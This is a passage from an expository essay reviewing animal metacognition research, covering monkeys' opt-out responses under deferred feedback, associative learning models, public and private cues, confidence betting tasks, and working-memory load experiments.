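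The monkeys still declined the most difficult trials. In their 2009 review, which previewed the experiment, Smith and colleagues argued that associations learned in one task would not have helped in the next. Couchman and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the opt-outs could reflect a higher-level process of monitoring decisions, which need not involve full self-awareness or consciousness.

The transfer is better evidence than another sparse-dense task would have been, because a monkey that had learned only to avoid intermediate densities would have had no reason to decline an intermediate ellipse. However, the hard trials in each task still lay in the middle of that task's scale, so difficulty was still connected to a position on a scale even though the stimuli were new.

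They had not removed the need for instruction either. A monkey new to the task cannot tell from an ellipse's shape which response the experimenters have assigned to it, so it has to learn this from rewards of some kind. It may learn it from the clearest examples, in which case it begins the hard trials with strong associations at both ends of the scale and none in the middle.

### Le Pelley's reply

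Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, replied directly to Couchman's group. Although the monkeys had met the most difficult trials only under deferred feedback, he denied that this ruled out associative learning. He showed that a simple reinforcement-learning model, in which an animal adjusts its responses according to the rewards they bring, could account for the experiment's key findings and for several other results that researchers had considered a challenge to associative models.

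Smith and colleagues later described the general design of such models. The simulated animal has a row of registers, one for each step along a scale such as pitch or density. Each register holds the strengths of the possible responses, which rise or fall with the results of trials. Opting out is then the strongest response near the threshold, for the same reason as in the response-strength model.

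This description leaves it unclear how deferred feedback could weaken the right register, because the result of a hard trial arrives only after several other trials, mixed with their results. An associative theorist could reply that the animal might learn from the mixed results anyway, or that it might learn nothing from the hard trials and rely on what it learned from the easy ones.

### Learning from mixed results

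In 2009, Smith and colleagues wrote that regrouping the feedback left the monkeys "no way" to link rewards to particular stimuli. In 2015, Smith and colleagues wrote instead that it made assigning credit "difficult". Simple arithmetic suggests that "difficult" is more accurate.

Suppose each block has *n* trials, and the animal credits every response in a block with the block's whole yield, counting pellets as gains and timeouts as losses. Let *m* be the average result of one particular response to one particular stimulus, and let *M* be the average result of a trial in general. If the experimenters mix the trials at random, the average credit that this response receives is

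*m* + (*n* − 1) × *M*

The second part is the same for every response, so it does not change their order. A response that usually succeeds still gets more credit than one that usually fails, and by the same margin as with immediate feedback.

The credit is much noisier than with immediate feedback, because it also depends on the outcomes of the other *n* − 1 trials in the block. Its variance is roughly *n* times as large, so the animal needs about *n* times as many trials to learn the same difference equally well. With blocks of six trials, learning that takes 100 trials with immediate feedback would take about 600. Macaques in these experiments do thousands of trials, so learning this way would be slow but possible.

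Still, the 2006 monkey apparently did not learn in this way. If he had learned from the mixed results which answers failed, he should have stopped calling bin 13 dense and declined it more often than bin 6. His misplaced breakpoint is therefore better evidence against this kind of learning than the procedure, which only made such learning harder.

The order of the feedback may also have accidentally rewarded opting out, which the experimenters had taken care not to reward. Food always came before timeouts, so it would usually follow the monkey's last response in a block, whether or not that response was correct. If a block could end with an opt-out, then opting out sometimes came just before a run of pellets. An associative learner could come to favor the opt-out response for this reason, and to favor it equally at every density.

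### Learning only from the easy trials

The second associative explanation requires no learning from hard trials. An animal that has earned food for a response to one stimulus also tends to make that response to similar stimuli, but less so the less similar they are. Psychologists call this generalization. A monkey that has learned to answer "sparse" at one end of the scale and "dense" at the other will have only weak tendencies toward either answer in the middle. The tendency to opt out can then be stronger than both, even if the monkey has never been penalized on an intermediate stimulus.

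A small model shows how this works. It uses invented numbers and is much simpler than a full simulation of the experiments. Whenever the animal makes a response to a very sparse or very dense box, the strength of that response, *V*, moves part of the way toward the reward, *r*:

new *V* = old *V* + *α* × (*r* − old *V*)

Here *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The strength rises quickly at first and then levels off as the reward becomes less surprising. Suppose that training leaves "sparse" with a strength of 0.61 at bin 1 and "dense" with a strength of 1 at bin 26. (The difference might arise if bright boxes catch the eye more and so support faster learning.) Away from the training boxes, each strength decays exponentially with distance. At bin *x* the strengths are

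sparse: 0.61 × exp(−(*x* − 1) / 18)

dense: 1 × exp(−(26 − *x*) / 18)

The opt-out response has a strength of 0.50 at every bin, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest.

| Bin | Strength of "sparse" | Strength of "dense" | Strength of opting out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.50 | sparse |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.50 | opt out |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 | opt out |
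| 13 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.50 | opt out |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.50 | dense |
| 26 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.50 | dense |

The two answers are equally strong at bin 9, so the model animal has the same misplaced breakpoint as the monkey. It opts out between about bins 4.5 and 13.5. Noise in its impressions would blur these limits, so that opting out rose and fell gradually across the bins. The animal would answer "sparse" when a box from bin 6 happened to look especially sparse, which is right, and "dense" when a box from bin 13 happened to look especially dense, which is wrong. It would therefore do well at bin 6 and badly at bin 13 while often declining both.

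I chose nothing here to make the opt-outs symmetrical.

 The starting strengths put the breakpoint at bin 9 by design, but the symmetry follows from the equations, because the strength of the better answer works out to

0.39 × exp(|*x* − 9| / 18)

This formula depends only on the distance from bin 9, in either direction. It doesn't include the true boundary between bins 13 and 14, because the animal has learned nothing about it. This explanation therefore predicts the equal rates at bins 6 and 13, which Smith and colleagues had called contrary to all associative interpretations. The equal rates do contradict any explanation in which penalties on hard trials drive the opt-outs.

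The model can also account for behavior after a change of task. A monkey that has earned food for its answers to very round and very flat ellipses will have weak tendencies toward both answers when it sees an ellipse in between. As Smith and colleagues said, its old associations with sparse and dense boxes are useless in the new task. But the opt-out response can keep its earlier moderate strength, and nothing else has to carry over for the model to work.

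The model's weak point is that the opt-out response must have moderate strength. At 0.35 the model animal would never opt out, and at 1.1 it would always opt out. The value has to work for the density task and also for lines and ellipses, where generalization may be steeper or shallower. Relief from timeouts, earlier training or accidental food at the end of a block might each give the response some strength, but none of them guarantees a suitable amount. Setting a new value for each task describes the transfer without explaining it. With a single value, the model makes a testable prediction about how much wider or narrower the hump should be in each new task.

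### The exchange of 2014

The disagreement became a dispute about how to do comparative psychology. In *Animal metacognition: A tale of two comparative psychologies* (2014), Smith and colleagues contrasted what they regarded as failed associative descriptions with an approach closer to mainstream cognitive science. They thought the second approach would strengthen comparative psychology as an empirical science. Le Pelley responded with a paper that had "Primate Polemic" in its title. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, he criticized attributing metacognition to animals and again explained their performance by associative learning.

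Smith's group objected that associative models could fit even the choices of a person who was clearly monitoring her own uncertainty. This objection is weaker against a model that learns, because such a model has to learn the monkeys' opt-outs from the feedback they received. If deferred feedback had ruled out every associative explanation, no such model could have succeeded.

Le Pelley's model therefore refutes the claim that associative learning could not produce the results. Like the earlier models, it does not show that the monkeys learned this way, so the word "explains" in his subtitle is too strong.

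In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers took a position between them. He endorsed the criticism of associative explanations and agreed that an obsessive focus on them was holding the field back. But he thought Smith's group had treated two meanings of metacognition as one. The first covers any process under executive control, meaning roughly that the animal directs it instead of reacting automatically. The second covers only processes that represent the animal's own mental states. He recommended studying the two separately, and then how they are related.

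His distinction clarifies the most that deferred feedback could show. If Le Pelley is wrong and the monkeys set their own cutoffs without guidance from rewards, they were organizing a decision for themselves, which is an executive achievement. They need not have represented their own uncertainty, because the cutoffs could still apply to densities, lengths and shapes.

Smith and colleagues wrote that deferring feedback blocks the normal pathways for procedural learning, the gradual, largely automatic way people and animals acquire habits. If so, any behavior that survives deferral must come from a more deliberate process. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) later disputed a related use of the method, in research by Smith's group on how people learn categories, in *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*. If deferral does not cleanly separate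 implicit from explicit learning in people, it is a doubtful way to sort monkeys' opt-outs into associative and deliberate ones.

### Combining the controls

In 2009 Smith and colleagues made a broader argument against the associative explanation. Association requires a stimulus and a reward that strengthens the response to it. They argued that the memory experiments had removed the stimulus and deferred feedback had removed the reward, so association could not explain the animals' behavior.

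Neither experiment removed both the visible cue to difficulty and the immediate reward. Hampton's monkeys could not judge difficulty from the picture, but they received food immediately after a correct choice. The monkey with deferred feedback had to wait for his food, but he could see the density of the box, which indicated how hard the trial was. A critic can therefore explain the first result by a learned reaction to faint memories and the second by generalization from easy boxes, since neither explanation has to account for behavior under both controls.

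Using two explanations where one might do is a disadvantage that grows with each new experiment. Subias and colleagues count deferred feedback among the controls behind the consensus they report, and they list Le Pelley's criticism among the early concerns that such controls addressed. But his 2012 paper was a reply to the deferred-feedback experiments. The consensus may well be right about the evidence as a whole and still overestimate what deferred feedback ruled out.

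A stronger experiment would combine the controls in one task. As in Hampton's design, the monkey would decide whether to take a memory test before seeing it. The experimenters would use the same pictures on easy and hard trials. They would give immediate feedback only when the memory was fresh, and hold back the other results until the end of a block. The monkey could still generalize from the fresh-memory trials, because a memory becomes gradually less like a fresh one as it fades. But it could no longer learn from the results of individual hard trials, or use anything on the screen to identify them.

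Smith and colleagues warned against separating uncertainty too sharply from error and punishment. Outside the laboratory, the three usually occur together, and animals learn from their mistakes when to be careful. They regarded this learning as a valid part of metacognition and wanted future studies to examine it instead of always removing it. On that view, evidence that a monkey learned from penalties when to decline would not by itself show that it lacked metacognition. The question would be whether the monkey had learned about particular boxes or about its own unreliability.

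### A box denser than any before

Generalization from easy trials makes a prediction that the decisional explanation does not. In the simplest version, a response is strongest at the stimulus that earned the reward and weakens in both directions. An experimenter could train a monkey on bins 1 to 26 and then, without feedback, show it a box far denser than bin 26. The monkey should opt out, because the box is unlike both the sparse and the dense boxes it knows, which should make both answers weak.

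A monkey that judges how far a box lies from its breakpoint should instead answer "dense" without hesitation, because the new box is the easiest the monkey has seen.

The test would be fair only if the box were very dense. Animals that have learned to tell two stimuli apart often respond most strongly to a stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the other. This effect, called peak shift, could lead an associative learner to answer "dense" to a box just outside the familiar range. Opting out would also be ambiguous, since a cautious monkey might decline any unfamiliar picture. But a confident "dense" to a box well beyond the range would be hard to explain by simple generalization. It would support the view that the monkey organizes its choices around a breakpoint, but it wouldn't show whether the monkey also monitors how reliable its own judgments are.

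## Were the animals reading their own behavior or a private signal?

To decline hard trials, a monkey needs some information about which trials are hard. Balanced pictures and deferred feedback limited where that information could come from, but the monkey could still use anything that happened during the trial, including its own hesitation. In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton sorted the possible sources by whether anyone else could have used them.

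He calls a source public if an outside observer could use it as well as the animal can, and private if only the animal has access to it. Suppose a friend asks a psychologist whether she can answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. The friend could guess this from her training and the kinds of questions six-year-olds ask. But if he asks whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, he has to wait while she searches her memory. She may judge her own ability correctly both times, but only her judgment about the title depends on private access.

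Hampton lists four things that could lead an animal to opt out.

| What guides the opt-out | Example | Test that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cue | A tone's pitch, or the length of a delay | Change the stimuli or conditions, and see whether the animal still declines hard trials at once |
| Behavioral cue | The animal's own hesitation | Make the animal decide before it sees the test |
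| Response competition | Neither answer attracts the animal strongly, so it does something else | Offer the opt-out before or after the answers, never alongside them |
| Introspection | The animal's memory of a picture is weak, and it responds to that weakness | None, so researchers infer it by excluding the others |

The test of whether Natua, the dolphin, was using environmental cues would be a new range of tones, with 3,100 Hz as the High tone and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the Low tones. If he had learned to avoid sounds near 2,085 Hz, he would have to learn again which tones to decline.

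Response competition differs from the other three because the animal needs no information about difficulty. Suppose opting out takes an animal one second whatever the stimulus, and it makes whichever response is ready first. It answers on an easy trial, where its answer is ready in half a second, and opts out on a hard trial, where neither answer is ready for a second and a half. Hampton compares this to a rat in a maze. A rat that knows where the food is runs straight there, while one that doesn't know wanders, without necessarily noticing that it doesn't know.

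By "introspection" he means that an animal perceives its own mental states, which he thinks might not require consciousness. He rated the main experiments against the three public explanations:

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Behavioral cues | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones | possible | possible | possible |
| Monkeys, pixel density | possible | possible | possible |
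| Rats, noise durations | possible | unlikely | excluded |
| Monkeys, four-picture lists | excluded | possible | possible |
| Apes and monkeys, food in tubes | unlikely | unlikely | possible |
| Monkeys, bets after answering | excluded | possible | excluded |
| Monkeys, choice before a memory test | excluded | unlikely | excluded |

He thought introspection was possible in every case. He rates his own 2001 experiment as the strongest evidence for it, but readers can easily check his reasons. Even there, he calls introspection only the most likely explanation, because nobody can be sure the list of alternatives is complete.

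Hampton also points out that a private signal can enter into associations by the same rules as a light or a sound. So evidence of a private signal would refute explanations based on public cues, but not associative explanations in general.

### Is wavering a symptom or a cue?

Natua's wavering near his threshold was public, since the observers at the pool could rate it, but he could presumably feel it too.

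Ken Sayers and his colleagues noted in *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey* that few researchers had described what animals do from trial to trial in these experiments. They watched one rhesus monkey work through sparse-dense problems. It opted out mainly on hard trials. When it opted out, it was slow to begin and to respond, and it wavered a lot on the way to its response, even after the researchers accounted for the trial's difficulty. It also made many errors on hard trials, but it wavered little when it made them.

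Among trials of equal difficulty, the monkey's wavering differed between those it answered and those it declined. If the density of the box had been the only influence on the monkey, its wavering should have been about the same in both. Something else therefore varied between these trials, and opting out was correlated with it.

Two accounts predict what Sayers and colleagues saw. In the first, uncertainty made the monkey both waver and opt out, and its errors without wavering came on trials when it was confident but mistaken. In the second, wavering was itself the cue to opt out. A monkey pulled toward both answers moves the cursor back and forth, and if such trials have often ended in timeouts, it can learn to choose the opt-out icon whenever it feels itself wavering. On trials when it happened not to waver, it had no cue to opt out, so it answered and was often wrong.

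Another possibility is that some of the wavering was simply part of opting out. A monkey that starts toward "sparse" and then changes its mind has to change direction to reach the opt-out icon, and an observer would score that as wavering.

Sayers and colleagues argued that their observations count against models in which an animal automatically looks for another option whenever a problem is hard. Their argument is fair, because the monkey often answered hard problems without hesitating. But a monkey that had learned to opt out when it wavered would also answer the hard problems on which it did not waver.

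The researchers also saw the monkey let its food pellets pile up and eat them during and after trials of every kind, including errors and opt-outs. They took this as evidence against the idea that food delivery and eating drive the behavior. The monkey often ate at the wrong time for eating to reward a particular response, but the sound of a pellet dropping could still have rewarded one. The rustle of wrapping paper might have rewarded the chimpanzees in Heyes's example in the same way.

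An experimenter could test whether wavering is a cue by producing it artificially. On some easy trials, the computer could make the cursor drift from side to side, forcing the monkey to correct it. If the monkey reads its own movements, it should opt out more often on those trials. If wavering is only a symptom, the drift should make little difference. However, the monkey might also opt out because the faulty cursor annoyed it. Adding the same drift to trials with a single obvious answer and no penalty would help measure the effect of annoyance.

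Hampton's early-choice design took the opposite approach and prevented wavering between answers by making the monkeys choose whether to take the test before they saw the answers. He admits one narrow exception, which is that a monkey might feel from its posture or general arousal that it is attentive and take the test only then. But his monkeys also declined tests when they had seen no picture to remember, so this explanation requires the picture to trigger the attentive state, which is possible but a lot to assume.

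Hampton also points to the older list experiment, in which Baker and another monkey, Abel, both declined most often when the probe had not been in the list. Declining made sense for Abel, who did badly on those probes, but was wasteful for Baker, who did well on them. Hampton suggests checking whether Baker was nevertheless slow to answer "not there". If so, Baker may have been declining whenever he noticed a delay, even where slowness was a poor predictor of error.

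*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* raises the difficulty that an animal using its own wavering may still qualify as metacognitive.

 

Observers can see an animal waver, but only the animal can feel the movement through proprioception, the sense of its own body. The same paper reports that in people such behavior contributes to judgments of confidence and difficulty, which psychologists ordinarily count as metacognitive. If relying on its own movements ruled out metacognition in an animal, it would rule out metacognition in some human judgments too.

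Monkeys may use such cues mainly as a fallback. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys used their own reaction times as a cue to confidence only when magnetic stimulation had disrupted their prefrontal activity. If the monkeys had always relied on reaction time, it should have mattered without stimulation too. The result suggests that another signal normally guides the judgment, but the experiment tested very few animals.

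### Seven explanations for looking again

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter introduced a different kind of test in 2001. They hid food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while the subject watched and sometimes out of its sight. The subject could choose only one tube, but could first bend down and look through them. Children, chimpanzees and orangutans tended to look when they had not seen where the food went, and to choose at once when they had. Marsh (2019) lists later versions with bonobos, gorillas, capuchins and two species of macaque.

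In the version for rhesus monkeys, Hampton and his colleagues gave few critical trials, so the monkeys had little chance to learn from rewards when to look. Each tube was equally likely to hold the food whether or not the monkey had watched, so the tubes gave no cue about when to look. But a monkey that knows where the food is may reach for it so readily that it never looks. Response competition between reaching and looking could therefore produce the whole pattern.

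Basile, Schroeder, Brown and colleagues addressed this problem in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys* (2015). They moved the task to a computer, where a monkey could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. The seven hypotheses make different predictions about when a monkey should choose to see the answer again.

| Hypothesis | Why the monkey looks again | What it predicts | Result |
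|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cue association | It has learned to look when it hesitates | Looking depends on hesitation, whatever the state of its memory | no support |
| Rote response learning | It has learned to look on certain types of trial | Looking does not track memory within one type of trial | no support |
| Expectancy violation | Something unusual happened | It looks after odd trials, but not after ordinary forgetting | no support |
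| Response competition | No answer attracts it strongly | Selective looking disappears when the answers are not available | no support |
| Generalized search strategy | It searches by habit for what it has not found | Looking does not depend on how well it remembers | no support |
| Postural mediation | It has not kept its body pointed at the answer | Looking depends on posture, not memory | no support |
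| Memory monitoring | Its memory is weak | It looks whenever memory is poor, for whatever reason | repeated support |

Postural mediation has a long history in memory research. Hampton recalls early experiments by Walter Hunter in which an animal in a start box saw a light come on above one of several doors and had to go to that door after a delay. Some animals did this by facing the correct door throughout the delay. They didn't need to remember the light, but if they had turned away, they would not have known which door to choose.

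The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether the experimenters had weakened it or it had varied naturally from trial to trial. The natural variation is stronger evidence of a private signal, because a monkey may notice what an experimenter does to weaken its memory and may learn to be cautious afterwards. It has no such event to notice when two trials follow the same procedure and it remembers one better than the other. Rote learning, surprise and habitual searching do not easily explain the result with natural variation.

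Basile and colleagues concluded that monkeys can use the strength of a memory as a discriminative stimulus, a cue that signals when a response will be rewarded. They considered this consistent with introspection. A critic who says the monkeys learned to look when their memory was weak would therefore agree with the researchers' conclusion.

It is less certain what the monkey detects when its memory is weak. Hampton describes three possibilities. The monkey might detect only that a memory is present, without access to its content. It might call up an image and respond to how vivid the image is, or it might try to recall the episode in which it saw the picture. Basile and colleagues found limited evidence that monkeys also monitored how easily a memory came. Nasrini, Dove-VanWormer and Hampton (2025), in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*,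 suggest that the signal may differ between familiarity and working memory, which an animal must actively maintain through a delay. The signal may also depend on when the animal makes its judgment.

### What carries over to a new task?

If a monkey uses a private signal of doubt, it should be able to use the same signal in an unfamiliar test. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response*, Washburn, Smith and Shields (2006) gave four monkeys the opt-out icon in two tasks that they already knew but had only done without it. The monkeys used the icon appropriately without further training.

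In one task, monkeys learned which of two pictures earned a reward. When a new pair first appeared, they could only guess. After one trial they could know the answer, because either their choice had been rewarded or the other picture had to be the right one. They opted out significantly less on trials where they might know the answer. In the other task, they had to match a picture when the alternative was its mirror image, which monkeys find hard.

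The monkeys carried over a use for the icon that did not depend on any particular density or shape. Washburn and colleagues concluded that monkeys "know when they do not know" and can learn a general symbol for it. But a monkey that had done the picture task many times had also guessed about many new pairs and been wrong half the time, so it could have learned that choosing between unfamiliar pictures is risky. Response competition is also consistent with the result, because a new pair and a mirror image both leave the monkey without a strongly preferred answer. Only a moderate tendency to choose the icon would have to carry over.

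In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace removed response competition by letting their monkeys bet after answering but before learning whether they were right. A high bet won three tokens if the answer was right and lost three if it was wrong. A low bet always won one token. The monkeys could later exchange tokens for food.

If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a high bet earns on average

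3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3

A high bet earns more on average than the single token from a low bet when *p* is above two thirds, so a monkey that wants the most tokens should bet high only when it is at least fairly confident.

The monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual judgments. They transferred the skill immediately to a new perceptual task and then to a memory task, in which they saw a series of pictures and then had to find one of them among nine pictures. They bet high more often when they were right. A learned reaction to lines or shapes could not explain this, because the memory task had neither.

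The monkeys bet just after answering, however, so they could have used the speed of their answers as a cue. Kornell and colleagues reported that slow responses were associated with both errors and low bets. A monkey could learn to bet low after a slow answer in one task, then apply that rule in any other task where slow answers are often wrong. Couchman's monkeys, who transferred their opt-out responses from boxes to lines and ellipses, could have used a similar rule.

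A change of task cannot exclude the rule, but a comparison within the data can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey gives 50 fast answers, of which 45 are right, and 50 slow ones, of which 30 are right. If it bets high after every fast answer and low after every slow one, it bets high on 45 of its 75 correct answers, or 60 percent, and on 5 of its 25 errors, or 20 percent. This looks like good self-knowledge. Among the fast answers alone, though, it bets high on right and wrong answers equally. A monkey with a further signal should still bet high more often on the right ones, so that

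P(high bet | right, *z*) > P(high bet | wrong, *z*)

where *z* stands for everything an observer can record, such as the stimulus, the response time and the amount of wavering. This turns Hampton's distinction into a measurement. If the inequality holds, the monkey's bets contain information about its accuracy that the observer lacks. The weak point is *z*, because a camera may miss a cue that the monkey can feel. Failing the test would not show that the monkey relied on its speed, either, since a private signal could control both its speed and its bets.

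Kornell and colleagues also found that monkeys could learn to request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. But the monkeys could see which problems were new, so they could have requested hints because those problems were unfamiliar.

A monkey that transfers a confidence response between tasks may not monitor itself equally well in both. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* measured confidence in four monkeys by how much time each was willing to wager on an answer. All four could, to some extent, tell right answers from wrong ones in both perception and memory, but this ability was highly specific to each domain. A review by Hampton (2019) also describes transfer across domains as real but possibly weak. A monkey might learn one general use for a bet and still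 rely on different signals in each domain when placing it.

### An illusion of confidence

People often judge what they know by how easily it comes to mind, which can mislead them. Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon (2019), in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans*, describe an experiment in which people studied words in large or small print. The participants expected to remember the large words better, but print size did not affect their recall.

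Ferrigno, Kornell and Cantlon adapted this illusion for monkeys in 2017. A monkey saw a line drawing and later had to find it among four drawings. It bet on its answer with the same tokens as before, in some sessions after choosing a drawing and in others before seeing the choices. The drawings were black on white in half the trials and a lower-contrast light gray in the other half. Contrast did not affect accuracy, but the monkeys bet high more often on the black drawings.

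Most experiments change confidence and accuracy together, so a factor that changes confidence but not accuracy is useful. Here the black and gray drawings had the same success rate, so even a monkey that remembered every past reward would have had no reason to treat them differently.

The monkeys also earned fewer tokens because of the illusion. If a monkey has an even chance of being right about a black drawing, a high bet earns nothing on average, while a low bet earns one token. The monkey therefore loses a token, on average, if the contrast leads it to bet high. If it has an 80 percent chance of being right about a gray drawing, a high bet earns 1.8 tokens on average, so it loses 0.8 by betting low.

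Ferrigno and colleagues argue that this illusion violates the basis of associative models, in which an animal makes the response with the higher payoff. The illusion does count against the behavioral economic model if the monkeys had finished learning what each bet was worth. It is weaker evidence against a model in which the animal is still learning. In the same study, the monkeys also bet higher on complex drawings and on drawings unlike the rest of the set, and those features did go with higher accuracy. A monkey could have learned that striking pictures are good bets and then generalized this to black drawings on a white screen, which would produce the same illusion.

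Such a monkey should gradually stop using contrast, because high bets on black drawings win no more often than high bets on gray ones. An experimenter could look for this decline over thousands of trials, but detecting it would take a lot of data because the effect of contrast was small to begin with.

The results for complexity and uniqueness are harder to interpret than the result for contrast. Ferrigno and colleagues analyzed only correct answers and argue that accuracy therefore cannot explain the link with bets, but a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Suppose a monkey remembers 80 percent of complex drawings and 60 percent of simple ones, and guesses right a quarter of the time when it has forgotten. It remembers about 94 percent of the complex drawings it gets right and 86 percent of the simple ones, so even a monkey that bet purely on the strength of its memory would bet higher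 on the complex drawings. The effects persisted when the researchers controlled for response time, so a rule about slow answers cannot fully explain the bets.

Contrast is a public cue by Hampton's definition, since anyone can see whether a drawing is black or gray, while how easily the monkey processes the drawing is private. The experiment cannot separate the two, because the darker drawing was presumably also easier to process. An experimenter could show some drawings briefly beforehand, which should make them easier to process later without changing how they look. If the monkeys then bet higher on those drawings with no gain in accuracy, contrast could not be the cue.

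People also rely on ease of processing when they judge how confident to be. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes an experiment on eyewitness memory in which brighter photographs made people more confident that they recognized a face, but less accurate. It also reports that people can learn to interpret ease differently, as they did when experimenters made true statements harder to read or told them that true statements are often difficult to process. So a person's confidence can depend on a private signal whose meaning came from experience, and a monkey that had learned to trust easy pictures would be doing something similar.

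## Is opting out a different kind of response from an ordinary learned one?

A monkey learns to answer "sparse" to sparse boxes because that answer has earned food. If it learns to opt out of middling boxes in the same way, opting out is another habit learned from reward, and whatever disturbs one response should disturb the others about equally. If something disturbs opting out but not the answers, the responses probably depend on partly different processes. Psychologists call such a result a dissociation.

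If something disrupts one response but not another, the two may still be the same kind of response, because the disrupted one may simply be harder. A headache may disrupt a person's algebra but not her addition for this reason, although both are math. The comparison is therefore informative only if the two responses are about equally difficult.

### A memory load on two macaques

In 2013 Smith's group gave macaques the sparse-dense task together with a second task that occupied their working memory, the limited store for information an animal is currently using. The experimenters expected the sparse and dense answers to run on habit and withstand the extra load, but they expected opting out to suffer if it depended on deliberate decision-making. The main comparison used Murph, whose curves came from the sparse-dense task, and another macaque, Lou.

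The load greatly reduced the monkeys' opt-outs but had little effect on how they sorted sparse boxes from dense ones. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2015 that associative modelers cannot explain this difference.

A monkey that stops opting out has to answer "sparse" or "dense" more often for boxes of middling density. Those answers were "spared" in the sense that the monkeys still gave them to the right boxes. But most of those boxes were easy, and when answers are nearly always right, some distraction can have little visible effect on accuracy. The comparison therefore resembles one between algebra and addition, where one task is harder than the other.

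A load might also have made the monkeys' impressions noisier, but noise alone should not make opt-outs scarce. Suppose a monkey opts out whenever its impression falls between two cutoffs, *a* and *b*. If the densities are evenly spaced and the cutoffs are far from both ends of the scale, then adding up its opt-out rates over all densities gives

Σ P(*a* < *x* < *b* | density) ≈ *b* − *a*

The total does not depend on how widely the impressions spread. Extra noise pushes the impressions of some middling boxes out of the region and brings in those of an equal number of easier ones, so the hump becomes lower and wider but keeps the same area. A fall in the total therefore means that the region itself has narrowed.

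The response-strength model can produce a narrower region if the strength of opting out falls. With Murph's values, it would have to drop from 0.108 to below about 0.006, a factor of 17, before he stopped opting out altogether. A load that weakened all three responses in the same proportion would change nothing, because the strongest response would still be the strongest. So an associative modeler can fit the result, contrary to what Smith and colleagues wrote, but only by assuming that the load weakens opting out in particular, which nothing in the model explains.

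### The same load on people

Coutinho, Redford and colleagues (2015), in *The interplay between uncertainty monitoring and working memory*, gave university students a similar test with a better comparison. Some students could opt out of hard boxes. Others had a "middle" response in the same place on the screen, which earned a point when the density was close to the boundary and lost a point otherwise. Both responses applied to the same boxes, but only the middle response was an ordinary category.

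Half the students in each group also had to remember two digits while they judged each box. The digits differed in value and in printed size, and afterwards the students had to say, for example, where the physically larger one had been. The three experiments differed mainly in how much practice the students had before the test. They had none with the opt-out in the first experiment, 20 trials in the second, and 170 in the third. The table gives the average share of trials on which students used each response, across all densities.

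| Practice with opting out | Opt-outs, no load | Opt-outs, load | "Middle", no load | "Middle", load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 2% | 14% | 25% |
| 20 trials | 10% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| 170 trials | 12% | 8% | 9% | 8% |

In the first two experiments, the load nearly eliminated opting out and roughly doubled the use of "middle". On the hardest boxes, opt-outs fell by almost one standard deviation in both experiments. The students' perception hardly changed. In the model that Coutinho and colleagues fitted to the first experiment, the spread of impressions was nine levels without the load and eight with it, but the region of uncertainty shrank from three levels to zero.

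This dissociation is stronger than the one in monkeys because the two responses changed in opposite directions on the same boxes. At least for beginners, opting out is not just a label for the middle category.

But the load also disturbed the ordinary response. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that students with spare working memory worked out from their mistakes that the middle category was narrow, while the others kept assuming it was as wide as its neighbors. If so, learning an ordinary category can draw on working memory too.

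With 170 practice trials, the effect on opt-outs shrank to about 0.4 standard deviations on the hardest boxes and was no longer statistically significant there. The students may have come to judge their uncertainty more automatically, perhaps by how strongly one answer attracted them. They may also have learned how much opting out was worth and made an effort to keep opting out. The two macaques had far more practice, at least 983 and 1,517 trials before the load began, but the load still disrupted their opt-outs. This fits poorly with the view that opting out is a habit, since habits usually become easier to combine with other work as they become established.

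### Does a load on memory reveal metacognition?

The experiment shows that macaques' opt-outs depend heavily on working memory. In his 2019 review, Hampton takes this as evidence that metacognition in monkeys uses cognitive resources. But this conclusion follows only if the opt-outs were metacognitive.

A monkey might use working memory to decide whether to opt out, yet not need to represent its own uncertainty. It might compare its impression with two remembered cutoffs, hold three options in mind instead of two, or briefly imagine making each response and choose the one that felt least bad. A working-memory load would impair all of these processes, but they would be metacognitive only in the broader of Carruthers's two senses, executive control.

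Human metacognition does not always need working memory either. Coutinho and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Bennett Schwartz in which a memory load made people report fewer tip-of-the-tongue states, the sense that a word is about to come. The load did not have the same effect on feelings of knowing, in which people judge whether they would recognize an answer they cannot recall. Both are standard examples of metacognition, so if a load does not disrupt one of them, sensitivity to load is a poor test of whether a judgment is metacognitive.

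Another possibility is that opting out looks optional. Students have to sort the boxes but do not have to skip any, and people under load tend to drop whatever a task does not seem to require. Coutinho and colleagues reply that opting out was the more valuable response to keep. They calculate that dropping it reduced the points a student could earn by more than twice as much as dropping "middle" would have. That reply works only if the students knew what opting out was worth, and beginners probably did not. The effect shrank in the experiment where students received regular summaries of points won, lost and saved, as one would expect if many of them had been undervaluing opting out.

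Other evidence also suggests that opting out differs from an ordinary learned response. Coutinho and colleagues describe a study in which strict deadlines reduced people's opt-outs but not their ordinary perceptual answers. Smith and colleagues report a brain-imaging study in which a wide network that included prefrontal cortex was more active when people opted out than when they correctly answered "sparse" or "dense". Correct answers went with more activity in visual areas and in the caudate nucleus and nucleus accumbens, which are involved in habit and reward. Difficulty could account for some of this contrast, because people opt out of hard trials and are mostly correct on easy ones.

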